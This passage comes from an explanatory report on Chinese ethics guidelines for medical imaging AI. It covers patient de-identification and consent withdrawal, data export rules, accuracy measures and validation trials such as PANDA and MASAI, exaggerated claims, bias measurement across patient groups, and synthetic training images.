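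*De-Identification Technique with Facial Deformation in Head CT Images* (2023) describes programs that make patients harder to identify by deleting or distorting the part of the image containing the face. The program mri_reface, which its developers presented at the US workshop, replaces the face with a different one. All of these programs change the image, which is a drawback if a tumour lies close to the face. Researchers have still matched some brain scans to photographs after defacing, and *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* uses a simulation to examine whether the reported match rates would hold more generally. A rate from a small group of volunteers is a poor guide to an archive of a million patients, where many faces look alike.

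The guidelines mention biometric information but not faces. According to the 2023 study of facial reconstruction, Japan's law on anonymised medical data requires organisations to treat head images as personal information depending on how well software can reproduce the face. A Chinese committee could adopt a similar rule for thin-slice head scans without waiting for the guidelines to change.

The chest CTs in the nodule study show no face, but they could still be used to identify a patient. Ribs, spines and implants vary from person to person, and a suitably trained program can learn to recognise two chest images of the same patient. An intruder would still need another image with a name attached. A more common risk is the information stored with the scan, which usually includes the patient's name, hospital number and scan date. Even without the name, a rare diagnosis at a small hospital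 on a known date may be enough to identify the patient.

Chen and colleagues argue that anonymisation no longer protects people effectively, because others can combine datasets. They add that combined data can single out a whole community and expose it to stigma, even if nobody in it is named. Individual consent does little to prevent this, so they suggest that researchers involve the community when designing the study.

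### Withdrawal after anonymisation or training

Once a scan is anonymised, the hospital can no longer trace it to the patient, so the patient can no longer withdraw it. Suppose a patient joins the nodule study in March, the hospital destroys the list of codes in April, and the patient withdraws in May. Nobody can then tell which of the 10,000 scans to delete, though the hospital could easily have found the right one while it still had the list.

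If the team deletes a scan after training, the scan's effect on the model's internal numbers remains, even though the model does not normally store the scan as a file.

The guidelines do not resolve either problem. A project can follow the principles on withdrawal and traceability (clauses 3.4 and 3.6) only if somebody keeps a record of which scan belongs to which patient, but clause 5.1 requires shared data to be irreversibly masked.

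The Personal Information Protection Law partly covers what happens when a patient withdraws consent, for scans that the hospital can still trace. Under Article 15, withdrawal does not invalidate what an organisation did with the data beforehand. Under Article 47, the organisation must then delete the data or, if deletion is technically difficult, only store and protect them. A team could reasonably argue that training it completed before the withdrawal remains lawful. The law does not address whether continuing to use the trained model counts as continuing to use the patient's data.

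The simplest remedy is to warn patients. The consent form can give the date after which the hospital will no longer be able to find a patient's scan, and explain that a trained model will keep what it learned from it. Article 19 of the 2023 Measures already requires the committee to check that participants know the effects of withdrawing. But a warning does not let patients withdraw a scan after that date, even though Article 17 entitles participants to withdraw unconditionally at any stage.

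A hospital could instead keep the list of codes and give researchers only coded scans, much as Gao's controlled approach would allow. When a patient withdraws, the hospital tells the researchers which code to look for, and they delete the scan. This gives patients longer to withdraw their scans. But the scans remain personal information, and the arrangement doesn't meet clause 5.1's standard for sharing.

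The guidelines encourage federated learning, a technique that avoids some of the sharing. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's numbers to a coordinator, which combines them. The scans stay at the hospital, which can remove a patient's scan before the next round of training, but the scan's effect from earlier rounds remains in the model.

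To remove those too, the team would have to retrain the model without the scan, which would be expensive to do after every withdrawal. "Machine unlearning" methods try to remove one example's influence without full retraining, but it is hard to verify that they have worked. It is more practical to leave withdrawn scans out of the next planned version, provided the team has recorded which scans each version was trained on. For the nodule study, the fairest arrangement would probably be for the hospital to keep the codes until training starts, tell patients that date, and exclude later withdrawals from the next version where it still can.

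### Security, agreements and sharing

The security rules cover a scan from collection to destruction. Under clause 3.4, large stores of data should have high-grade protection, but the clause does not define "high-grade". The reference list includes national standards on data security and on grading the protection of computer systems, but no clause requires a particular level from any of them. One listed standard covers security testing for mobile devices and is not obviously relevant to a hospital's scan archive.

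Under Clause 5.1, a data-use agreement should state what the data are for and who may use them, and cover access control, encrypted storage, and backup and recovery. The parties should also monitor and audit use so that they can later establish who did what. For the nodule scans, named engineers could open encrypted files through personal accounts, and the hospital could review the access log every month.

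The list does not include a ban on trying to identify patients, a limit on passing the scans to others, or a deletion date. Article 28 of the 2023 Measures partly covers deletion by requiring the hospital to supervise what happens to the data after the study. A hospital should write all three terms into the contract, particularly if it doubts that its anonymisation is perfect.

Under clause 5.3, the ethics committee checks that the data come from a lawful source, that the provider has formally authorised their use, and that the project defines who may see and share them. The research team also needs an emergency plan for data security risks. Article 18 of the Measures already requires researchers to submit proof of the source of their data.

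Under the same clause, data sharing should follow the FAIR principles, meaning that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, the team would list its nodule collection in a searchable catalogue, use standard file formats, and describe the scanners and labelling methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Chen and colleagues explain that users get access through authorisation, so a collection can be FAIR and still require an application and a signed agreement.

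FAIR sharing and privacy can still conflict. Detailed descriptions make a collection more useful, but exact dates, the names of small hospitals and rare diagnoses make patients easier to identify. The guidelines also require sharing to comply strictly with the law, which suggests that privacy should take priority. A team can often publish the scanner model and slice thickness in the catalogue and release patient details only to approved users.

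### Sending scans abroad

The guidelines contain no rule on exporting scans, so a team with a foreign partner has to follow general data law. If the scans can still identify patients, the Personal Information Protection Law requires a lawful export route, such as an official security assessment, certification or a standard contract with the recipient. A hospital that relies on patients' consent also needs their separate consent for the transfer.

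Under national provisions issued in March 2024, an organisation generally needs the security assessment once it has exported sensitive information about 10,000 or more people since 1 January of the current year. Below that number, it can usually use certification or the standard contract instead. The hospital in the example would reach the threshold if it sent its whole collection abroad in one calendar year.

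Anonymised scans fall outside the privacy law, but they may still count as "important data", which China controls to protect national security and the public interest. Jiangsu's trial measures for data exports from its free-trade zone require organisations to identify and declare such data. They also set up a "negative list" system, in which officials list the data that need export controls. A hospital should check its local and sector rules before sending anonymised scans abroad.

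China's stricter rules on human genetic resources, which involve licences, filings and advance reports, do not cover scans alone. Article 2 of the 2023 implementing rules expressly excludes imaging, clinical, protein and metabolic data from human genetic resource information. Peking University's December 2025 guide says only that the category "generally" excludes imaging data.

The rules may change for scans linked to genetic data. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the National Health Commission released new draft rules for comment on 8 May 2026. The commission took over this area from the science ministry on 1 May 2024, according to a note by the law firm Han Kun. Article 3 of the draft excludes only "purely" imaging data, and it counts disease information linked to gene sequences as genetic resource information. A folder of chest CTs alone would still be excluded. A collection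 that links each CT to the patient's genome and cancer diagnosis would contain genetic resource information with or without the draft, but under the draft the linked diagnosis would count too. The scans might also lose their exclusion, since they would no longer be purely imaging data.

This affects the models combining images, records and genetic data that clause 5.2 encourages. A team planning such a model with a foreign partner should settle the genetic-resource question before linking the datasets. It could also keep the genetic data in China and share only the scans, but it would still have to follow the export rules for scans.

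## How must a model's accuracy be shown?

The guidelines call for a series of tests, from repeated runs on the same scans to studies in several hospitals, but set no minimum score. All of these tests compare the model's output with labels, the marks and diagnoses that people attach to the scans, so errors in the labels make the scores wrong too.

### Labels and data quality

Clause 5.1 calls for professional and accurate labelling. A team's common standard should cover who may label the scans, how they outline a nodule, which visible signs count and how to measure those signs. In the nodule study, for example, the standard would have to specify whether labellers include the hazy rim around a solid spot, because this affects the spot's measured size. The clause does not set a minimum qualification, the number of labellers per scan or a way to resolve disagreements, so each team has to decide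 these for itself.

Under the same clause, datasets should have a clear origin and demonstrable scientific quality. Researchers should consider whether the scans already existed or were collected for the study, which patients they came from, and whether the labelling was sound. A team that downloads a public collection of chest CTs may be unable to find out who marked the nodules, and would then struggle to meet this clause even if the images were good.

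Wrong labels distort both training and testing. In training, a model copies any mistake that labellers make consistently. If they tend to overlook nodules next to the chest wall, the model learns to ignore spots there. In testing, the same mistake can make a bad model look better than a good one. Suppose the test scans contain 100 nodules and the labellers marked only 90. A model that finds all 100 is scored as having 10 false alarms, so its precision appears to be 90%. A model that finds only the 90 marked nodules gets a perfect score, although it misses 10. Testing on scans from a second hospital would not reveal the problem if the labellers there made the same mistake.

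The best protection is to check labels against evidence other than the same image. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* for PANDA, a model for detecting pancreatic cancer on plain CT, which uses no injected contrast agent. They trained it on scans of 3,208 patients from one Shanghai institution. Laboratory examination of tissue removed in surgery confirmed the lesions, and two years of follow-up confirmed that the patients labelled healthy were healthy. Tumours are hard to see on plain CT but clearer on contrast scans, so the team took outlines drawn on contrast scans of the same patients and transferred them to the plain scans.

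Relying on surgical tissue limits a test to patients who had an operation, and their lesions tend to be more serious than those in the general population. When Cao and colleagues later tested PANDA on everyone who passed through the hospital, they had to rely largely on doctors' diagnoses. Of the 97 patients with chronic pancreatitis in that test, 94 had no biopsy or surgery. A team often has to choose between very reliable labels and a realistic group of patients, so a good set of studies includes both.

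### What the three measures show

Each result for a patient falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a person with the disease whom the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is one whom it misses. A true negative (TN) is a person without the disease whom the model clears, and a false positive (FP) is a false alarm. The three measures that the guidelines define are ratios of these counts:

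- Sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP)
- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

As in the earlier example of 1,000 chest CTs, precision changes with prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. The table shows results for a model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 10,000 people.

| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
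| True positives | 95 | 1,900 |
| False negatives | 5 | 100 |
| False positives | 990 | 800 |
| True negatives | 8,910 | 7,200 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 70% |

At 1% prevalence, which is high for a single cancer in screening, the model raises about ten false alarms for every case it finds. A developer could test the model at a specialist clinic, report a precision of 70% quite honestly, and still mislead a screening programme that bought it. The programme can work out its own figure if it knows its prevalence *p*:

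Precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

At 1% prevalence, this model's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99% for half its alarms to be correct. Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, does not reflect this problem. The model's overall accuracy at that prevalence is 90%, while a program that labeled everyone disease-free would score 99%.

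PANDA shows how much this matters for a rare cancer. In a group of 16,420 consecutive patients, 44 had pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the common and very deadly form of pancreatic cancer. PANDA's sensitivity for this cancer was 95.5% and its specificity was 99.8%, yet its precision was only 56%, meaning that 42 of the roughly 75 people it flagged had the cancer. A panel of doctors also reviewed 156 false alarms for pancreatic lesions of any kind and found that 80 pointed to other disease in or near the pancreas. Leaving those cases out raised the precision for cancer to 68.9%. The adjusted figure helps in judging how many follow-up tests were wasted, but leaving out false alarms can only raise precision, so the unadjusted 56% is the better guide.

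All of these figures are estimates, and small tests give rough ones. If a model finds 95 of 100 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well) runs from roughly 89% to 98%. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 93.5% to 96%. PANDA found 85.7% of the smallest cancers in its first test, but the test included only 14 of them, so the interval ran from 64% to 100%. In a later test with 283 such cancers, it found 92.2%, with an interval of 89% to 95%.

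If 1% of people have a disease, a study needs about 10,000 participants to include 100 people who have it. Under clause 5.3, the ethics committee checks whether the planned sample size is reasonable, but the guidelines don't call for researchers to report confidence intervals. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for wrong labels or for patients who differ from those in the test.

### What counts as an "appropriate standard"?

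Clause 5.2 gives no figure for the "appropriate standard" (适宜标准) of accuracy and does not specify who should choose one. None of the three experts Liu quoted proposed a figure either.

There is a good case for fixed thresholds, because without them one hospital's ethics committee could accept a nodule model with 85% sensitivity while another rejected it. A team could also see its results before deciding what counts as appropriate. Many clinical trials avoid this by setting their pass mark in advance. One trial of AI for liver lesions, listed on the trial-tracking site Syfrah, uses the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The trial succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the AUC is above 0.90, so a small trial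 with a lucky result would probably fail.

The main argument against a single threshold is that tasks differ in difficulty. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* tested one program on CT scans of 277 patients with colorectal cancer. On a combined measure of detecting and locating liver lesions, the program scored 0.82 out of 1 for lesions of at least 10 millimetres and 0.53 for those of 5 to 9 millimetres. The radiologists scored only slightly higher, at 0.86 and 0.60. If the pass mark were 0.8, both the program and the radiologists would fail on small lesions. Such a threshold would also give developers a reason to fill their test sets with large lesions.

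The right balance between the measures also depends on what the model is for. Lowering the cut-off score usually raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that false alarms in breast screening cause anxiety and can lead to unnecessary invasive procedures. Missed cancers delay treatment. PANDA's developers tuned its detection stage to 99% specificity because they wanted to screen large numbers of mostly healthy people. A program that helps emergency doctors find brain bleeds would need a different balance, since a missed bleed can kill within hours.

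A single national minimum would therefore probably do more harm than good, but a separate minimum for each study would avoid these problems. An ethics committee could ask the nodule team to set its minimum sensitivity and specificity before testing, justify them by comparison with radiologists on the same kind of nodule, and require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet them. The guidelines would allow this, and it would give the committee a specific standard to check instead of a vague phrase.

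### From repeat runs to ordinary care

Clause 5.2 lists several kinds of test but does not specify how many a model must pass before doctors use it. (A commercial product must also meet the device regulator's evidence rules.) The tests have a natural order, because each can reveal faults that the earlier ones cannot.

| Test | In the nodule study | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run the model again on the same scans, and have another team repeat the work from the written method | Results that depend on chance or on a setting nobody recorded |
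| Internal validation | Test it on new patients from the training hospital | A model that has memorised its training scans |
| Tests across devices, hospitals and populations, including external validation | Test it on other scanners and on patients from other hospitals | Reliance on one scanner's image quality or one hospital's mix of patients |
| Prospective clinical trial | Enrol patients first, then let radiologists use the model | How doctors respond to its alarms, and whether treatment or health changes |
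| Multicentre real-world study | Follow its use in ordinary care at several hospitals | Rare diseases, poor scans and workload problems that a tidy trial excludes |

The clause also sets a goal for this testing, which is that a model should both score well on technical measures and bring patients a measurable health benefit. This is one of the most demanding goals in the guidelines, and few imaging models anywhere have met it.

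PANDA's results show what the middle steps can add.

| Test | Patients | Finding any pancreatic lesion: sensitivity / specificity | Identifying the cancer: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 291 | 94.9% / 100% | 92.6% / 97.3% |
| External, nine centres | 5,337 | 93.3% / 98.8% | 90.1% / 95.7% |
| Consecutive patients | 16,420 | 84.6% / 99.0% | 95.5% / 99.8% |

PANDA lost little accuracy at other hospitals, which included centres in Taiwan and the Czech Republic. But its sensitivity for lesions of any kind was almost nine percentage points lower in consecutive patients than in the external test. Of the 28 lesions it missed in these patients, 25 were benign cysts, mostly under 10 millimetres. Such cysts were probably rare in the earlier tests because surgeons seldom remove them. Its specificity for cancer rose, most likely because nearly all the consecutive patients had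 a normal pancreas. In the external test, 932 patients had other pancreatic lesions, which are easier to mistake for cancer.

Testing on consecutive patients also exposed PANDA to acute pancreatitis, which it had not learned to recognise. Cao and colleagues retrained it and tested the new version on 4,110 more patients. It produced over 80% fewer false alarms than the original. But both groups of patients came from the Shanghai institution that had supplied the training scans, and the researchers ran the model on past scans. The study was therefore neither multicentre nor prospective, and clause 5.2 calls for both.

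### How far accuracy falls at other hospitals

Most models lose some accuracy in external validation, and a minority lose a lot. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of CT and MRI models and found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. It also cites an older review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10, which could take a model from very good to mediocre.

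The AUC can also stay steady while one of the other measures falls sharply. A model for detecting neck fractures had a sensitivity of 85% in internal testing and 86% in an external test on older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. It would therefore raise five times as many false alarms among patients without a fracture. The external test included only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

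Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity falls most, but their data don't support this well. Only four of the six studies gave specificity for both tests. It fell sharply in the neck fracture study, barely changed in one, and rose in two. Their summary table also lists a study of MRI scans of the nasopharynx, behind the nose, as detecting prostate cancer. The older and much larger review is better evidence that accuracy usually falls.

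Some models do as well or better on external tests. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, found three that had been tested externally. The AUC of one rose from 0.864 to 0.931, another's rose slightly and the third's barely changed. The large rise may have come from a different mix of patients at the second hospital rather than from a better model, so a good external result needs as much scrutiny as a bad one.

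Published results may also make models look more robust than they are, because many teams never run an external test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in only 18.8% of studies, and suggests that teams with stronger models may be more willing to run one. It also recommends that researchers state which kind of validation they did, since testing on a second public dataset gives much weaker evidence than testing at several hospitals. This recommendation would be a useful addition to clause 5.2, which does not specify how many outside hospitals a team needs or how different they should be.

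### Trials with patients

Laboratory comparisons with doctors are a poor guide to how a model will perform in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, reports that AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 in mammogram reader studies, where radiologists read a selected set of images for research. But the two performed about equally when researchers compared AI with radiologists' original decisions in consecutive screening patients.

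The best trial evidence comes from breast screening, especially the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The AI's output determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

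The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded, since the top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. The result is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a modest increase, so the trial did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

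*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut screen-reading work by 44.2%. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the difference in cancers found was not quite significant in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Even a trial of that size could barely establish a difference of one cancer per 1,000 women.

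Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because screening found more cancers, and less because interval cancers fell. Sensitivity in screening is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so the extra cancers found would have raised it to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, finding them would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The argument is reasonable, but data on advanced cancers and deaths over a longer period would be more convincing.

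Two other trials support the view that AI can help with screening without finding fewer cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI gave a detection rate 1.04 times as high, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.09. In AI-STREAM, a trial in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without. The 2026 mammography review combined these two trials with MASAI but advised against using the combined figure, because the trials addressed different questions. A Chinese hospital should look for the trial closest to its own way of working, which is probably the Korean trial if one doctor reads each mammogram.

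Evidence of patient benefit is weaker for pancreatic cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) found no study showing that AI on pancreatic scans leads to earlier-stage diagnosis, more successful surgery or longer survival. The review discusses the PANORAMA and PANDA studies. In PANORAMA, which was international, an AI system reading contrast CT had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for 68 radiologists. In the PANDA study of past scans, researchers invited patients with newly found lesions for an MRI, but because of the pandemic only one came. That patient had surgery for a small tumour of a less common type.

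Doctors at a hospital in Ningbo have used PANDA in a clinical trial since November 2024. The model had analyzed more than 180,000 CT scans and helped find about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them early, according to Tech Newsday's *AI tool is flagging pancreatic cancer early in China*. Zhu Kelei, the head of the pancreatic department, said that one could "100 percent" say AI had saved these patients' lives. The share of early cancers is encouraging because doctors usually find this disease late, but the figures cannot support such certainty without a comparison group. Earlier diagnosis also makes measured survival longer even when the patient lives no longer. A patient who would die in 2030 either way has two more years of measured survival if diagnosed in 2026 instead of 2028. Researchers told The New York Times, in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*,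 that they needed more real-world data to weigh early detection against false alarms and unnecessary tests.

More data are coming, but they may not settle the question. A study in Zhejiang, also listed on Syfrah, is meant to include 100,000 people and test whether a newer version, PANDA Pro, helps doctors notice lesions they would otherwise miss. Another is due to enrol 5,000 people and finish its main data collection in December 2029, according to BiotechHunter's *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT*. This second study is observational and won't randomly assign patients to screening with or without AI, so any difference in survival will be hard to attribute to the model.

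In the most recent large Chinese study, *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LiON on contrast CT scans of 6,443 patients and tested it on past scans from 22,251. They then ran a prospective trial, in which LiON read scans from more than 10,000 patients over two months and helped doctors find 15 tumours they had overlooked, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026). The tumours averaged about 1 centimetre across, and finding them changed the patients' treatment.

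This trial goes further than the PANDA study because doctors acted on the results. A change in treatment is closer to a health benefit than a high AUC is. But all the patients had AI support, so the trial can't show whether they lived longer than they would have without it. Xinhua didn't report the number of false alarms, which a hospital would need to judge whether finding one extra tumour in roughly 700 patients was worth the work.

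### Exaggerated results

Part 6 prohibits one-sided or false claims and says researchers should not mislead the public. Under clause 4.4, they should also keep conflicts of interest from influencing study design, data collection, analysis or commercial use. Neither provision explains how to tell an exaggerated result from a fair one.

The most common problem in research papers is probably presenting a small difference as a real improvement. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. The papers dealt with either classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows cancer, or segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour. In more than 80% of them, researchers claimed that a new method beat earlier ones. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of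 the segmentation papers included a test of statistical significance to support this.

In classification papers, the median gain in accuracy was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images, so the better method got about five more images right. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the new method was not really better. This probability was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. For segmentation papers, the corresponding shares were 53% and 25%. Establishing a difference of 0.01 in classification would take at least eight times as many test images, or about 4,000.

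These estimates depend on how often two models get the same images right. Papers rarely report this, so the researchers used typical values from other datasets, and the conclusion held when they tried higher and lower values. The finding applies to papers that introduce new methods, not to clinical trials. A claim that may be false is not necessarily fraud, and many authors probably believed that their method was better. The calculation would also miss some problems, such as trying many versions on the same test images and reporting only the best.

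An ethics committee could reduce this kind of exaggeration by asking for a confidence interval on the difference in accuracy between two methods tested on the same patients. If the nodule team claimed to beat an older model by one percentage point, the committee could then check whether the interval included zero.

Press coverage often claims more than the papers do. The cancer news site ecancer, in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, reported that AI "reduces" later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%, although the MASAI result is also consistent with no reduction. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* described the trial as the first to show that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer. Xinhua's headline on the LiON trial mentioned 15 missed "liver cancer cases", but according to the article, the tumours had spread to the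 liver from cancers elsewhere.

The clearest exaggeration came from Alibaba, whose research arm helped develop PANDA. *DAMO Academy’s AI Breakthrough Makes Pancreatic Cancer Easier to Detect*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, claimed that the model had found changes caused by pancreatic cancer in 31 patients whom doctors had missed. The study lists 31 missed lesions, but only two were pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, while 16 were cysts or similar growths and six were pancreatitis. Part 6 addresses the scientists and technical staff who do the research, not their employers' publicity departments, so it would not clearly cover an article like this.

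## What do the guidelines ask about bias and artificial training images?

Under the guidelines, researchers should look for bias at every stage of a project, measure it and correct it, though each team has to choose its own measure. They may train models on artificial images if they label the images and explain how they made them. Researchers often generate images to make up for patients missing from the real data, and these images can reduce bias or make it worse.

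### The bias provisions

Under clause 3.2, the fairness principle, researchers should deal with algorithmic discrimination and bias against groups. The clause lists children, older people and patients with rare diseases as vulnerable groups. The list is open-ended, so it could include ethnic minorities or patients of small rural hospitals, but the text mentions neither.

Under clause 5.2, researchers should actively look for bias when they collect data, label it, train the model and evaluate it. They should set up numerical indicators of bias, monitor them, and update the algorithm when necessary. They should also prevent any bias from leading to discrimination against the patients whose scans the model analyzes.

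Bias at the collection stage is easiest to see with children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public datasets and found that children supplied less than 1% of the data. A model trained on almost no chest images from children has little chance to learn what a healthy child's chest looks like. Only 17% of the medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration carry a label for use in children.

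Labelling can add errors that affect some groups of patients more than others. Large X-ray collections often get their disease labels from software that reads the radiologists' reports. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) warns that the software's mistakes could compound other biases. Suppose that reports on frail older patients often say only "unchanged since last week". The software would find no disease in the text, and a model trained on its labels would learn to treat X-rays of those sick patients as healthy.

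A model may learn a shortcut in training. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on collapsed lungs with and without drains. All six did worse without them, so the models probably rely partly on the drain. This is a serious fault because a patient with no drain may not have been treated yet.

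A high overall score can then hide poor performance in some groups. Models that detect COVID-19 on chest CT routinely reach an overall AUC above 0.99. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Mahmoud Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) splits the results of one such model by age and sex. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the model averaged 0.78 across ten groups but scored 0.17 in the worst.

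### How an average hides a gap

Suppose the nodule team tests its model on 1,000 patients who have the disease, 100 of them over 80.

| | Patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 900 | 846 | 54 | 94% |
| Over 80 | 100 | 82 | 18 | 82% |
| All | 1,000 | 928 | 72 | 92.8% |

The model misses 18% of patients over 80 and 6% of younger patients. Patients over 80 make up a tenth of all patients but account for a quarter of the missed cases. Overall sensitivity still looks good at 92.8%, only 1.2 points below the figure for younger patients.

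Splitting the results helps only if each group is large enough. With 100 patients over 80, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from about 73% to 88%, which is clearly below 94%. If the test had included only 20 such patients and the model had found 17, the interval would have run from about 64% to 95%, and the team could not have told whether there was a gap. Getting enough cases is even harder for rare diseases. In a Seoul study of X-ray reports, described below, only 10 of 478 patients had miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs. None of the five models found the nodules in any of these patients, but ten cases are too few to compare models or hospitals.

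### Which measure of bias?

The guidelines prescribe no bias measure, and a model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. There are at least three reasonable candidates:

- The difference in sensitivity between groups, which is 12 points in the example, shows who bears the missed diagnoses.
- The difference in precision shows whose positive results are less reliable.
- The difference in AUC shows whether the model separates sick from healthy people equally well in each group, whatever the cut-off.

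Sensitivity and precision conflict whenever a disease is more common in one group. The table below assumes 1,000 people in each group and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both.

| | Younger people | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 50 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 180 |
| False alarms | 95 | 80 |
| Precision | 32% | 69% |

This model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but it is biased against younger people when judged by precision, because two-thirds of their positive results are wrong. The team could raise the cut-off for younger people to reduce their false alarms, but the model would then miss more of their disease. No adjustment can make all three figures equal across the groups unless the disease is equally common in both or the model makes no false alarms.

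The AUC can also conflict with sensitivity. If a model gives all older patients somewhat lower scores, it may still rank the sick above the healthy within that group, so its AUC there stays high. But with the same cut-off for everyone, the model would miss more of the older patients who are sick.

Moroianu and colleagues found this kind of conflict when they tried to correct a chest X-ray model and then tested it on PadChest, a Spanish collection. The AUC gap between the best- and worst-served groups by age and sex rose from 0.295 to 0.315. The gap in underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients the model calls healthy, fell from 60 to 49 percentage points. The rise in the AUC gap could be chance, because the confidence intervals overlap widely, but the fall in the underdiagnosis gap is clear. A team that reported only one of these measures could have claimed success or failure, depending on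 which it chose.

In *医疗领域大模型伦理风险识别、治理及前瞻研究*, Chinese researchers Liu Liu, Zhang Xin and colleagues (2025) suggest that a high-risk medical model's AUC should differ by no more than 0.05 between groups, and that developers should submit a bias test on at least 300 real cases before clinical use. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce than clause 5.2. But if a tenth of the 300 patients were over 80, the test would include only 30 of them, some without the disease, and could easily miss a gap larger than 0.05.

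For a nodule detector, the difference in sensitivity between groups is probably the best main measure, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an extra scan. The team should also report each group's sensitivity and false alarms. Otherwise it could close the gap without helping anyone, by missing more nodules in younger patients.

### Do corrections survive a move to another hospital?

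Recent studies suggest that corrections for bias can partly hold when a model is used on data from elsewhere. Moroianu and colleagues note that earlier methods for training fairer models often failed on outside data and sometimes lowered overall accuracy. They trained a model first on synthetic X-rays with balanced numbers of patients by sex and ethnicity, then on real X-rays from a Boston hospital. On three outside collections, the AUC gap shrank by 16% on average, although it rose at PadChest, and the underdiagnosis gap shrank by 19% to 23%. This is a real improvement, but the remaining 49-point gap at PadChest is very large.

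A fourth collection, from Vietnam, couldn't be checked for bias because age or sex was missing for more than 83% of the patients. A Chinese hospital that deletes ages when it anonymises its scans would create the same problem for anyone testing a model on them.

In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Yasin Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) deliberately created a bias by choosing training X-rays in which fluid around the lungs was associated with one sex. They then added synthetic images to break the link and tested the trained models on another hospital's X-rays. The AUC gap between the sexes fell only from 0.021 to about 0.019 or 0.020, depending on the method. The gap between age groups, which they had not tried to correct, fell from 0.087 to between 0.052 and 0.077. The gap between the sexes was small to begin with, but the result shows that a team should also measure gaps it did not set out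 to correct.

None of these tests used scans from mainland China. Clause 5.2 separately calls for tests across hospitals and populations, and a team that runs them could report each hospital's results by age group with little extra work.

### How researchers make synthetic scans

Most of these studies generated images with a diffusion model. In training, researchers add random noise to real scans, and the program learns to remove it using a written description of each scan. Afterwards, the program can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that fits a new description. The image shows no actual patient, although the program learned what a chest looks like from real patients' scans.

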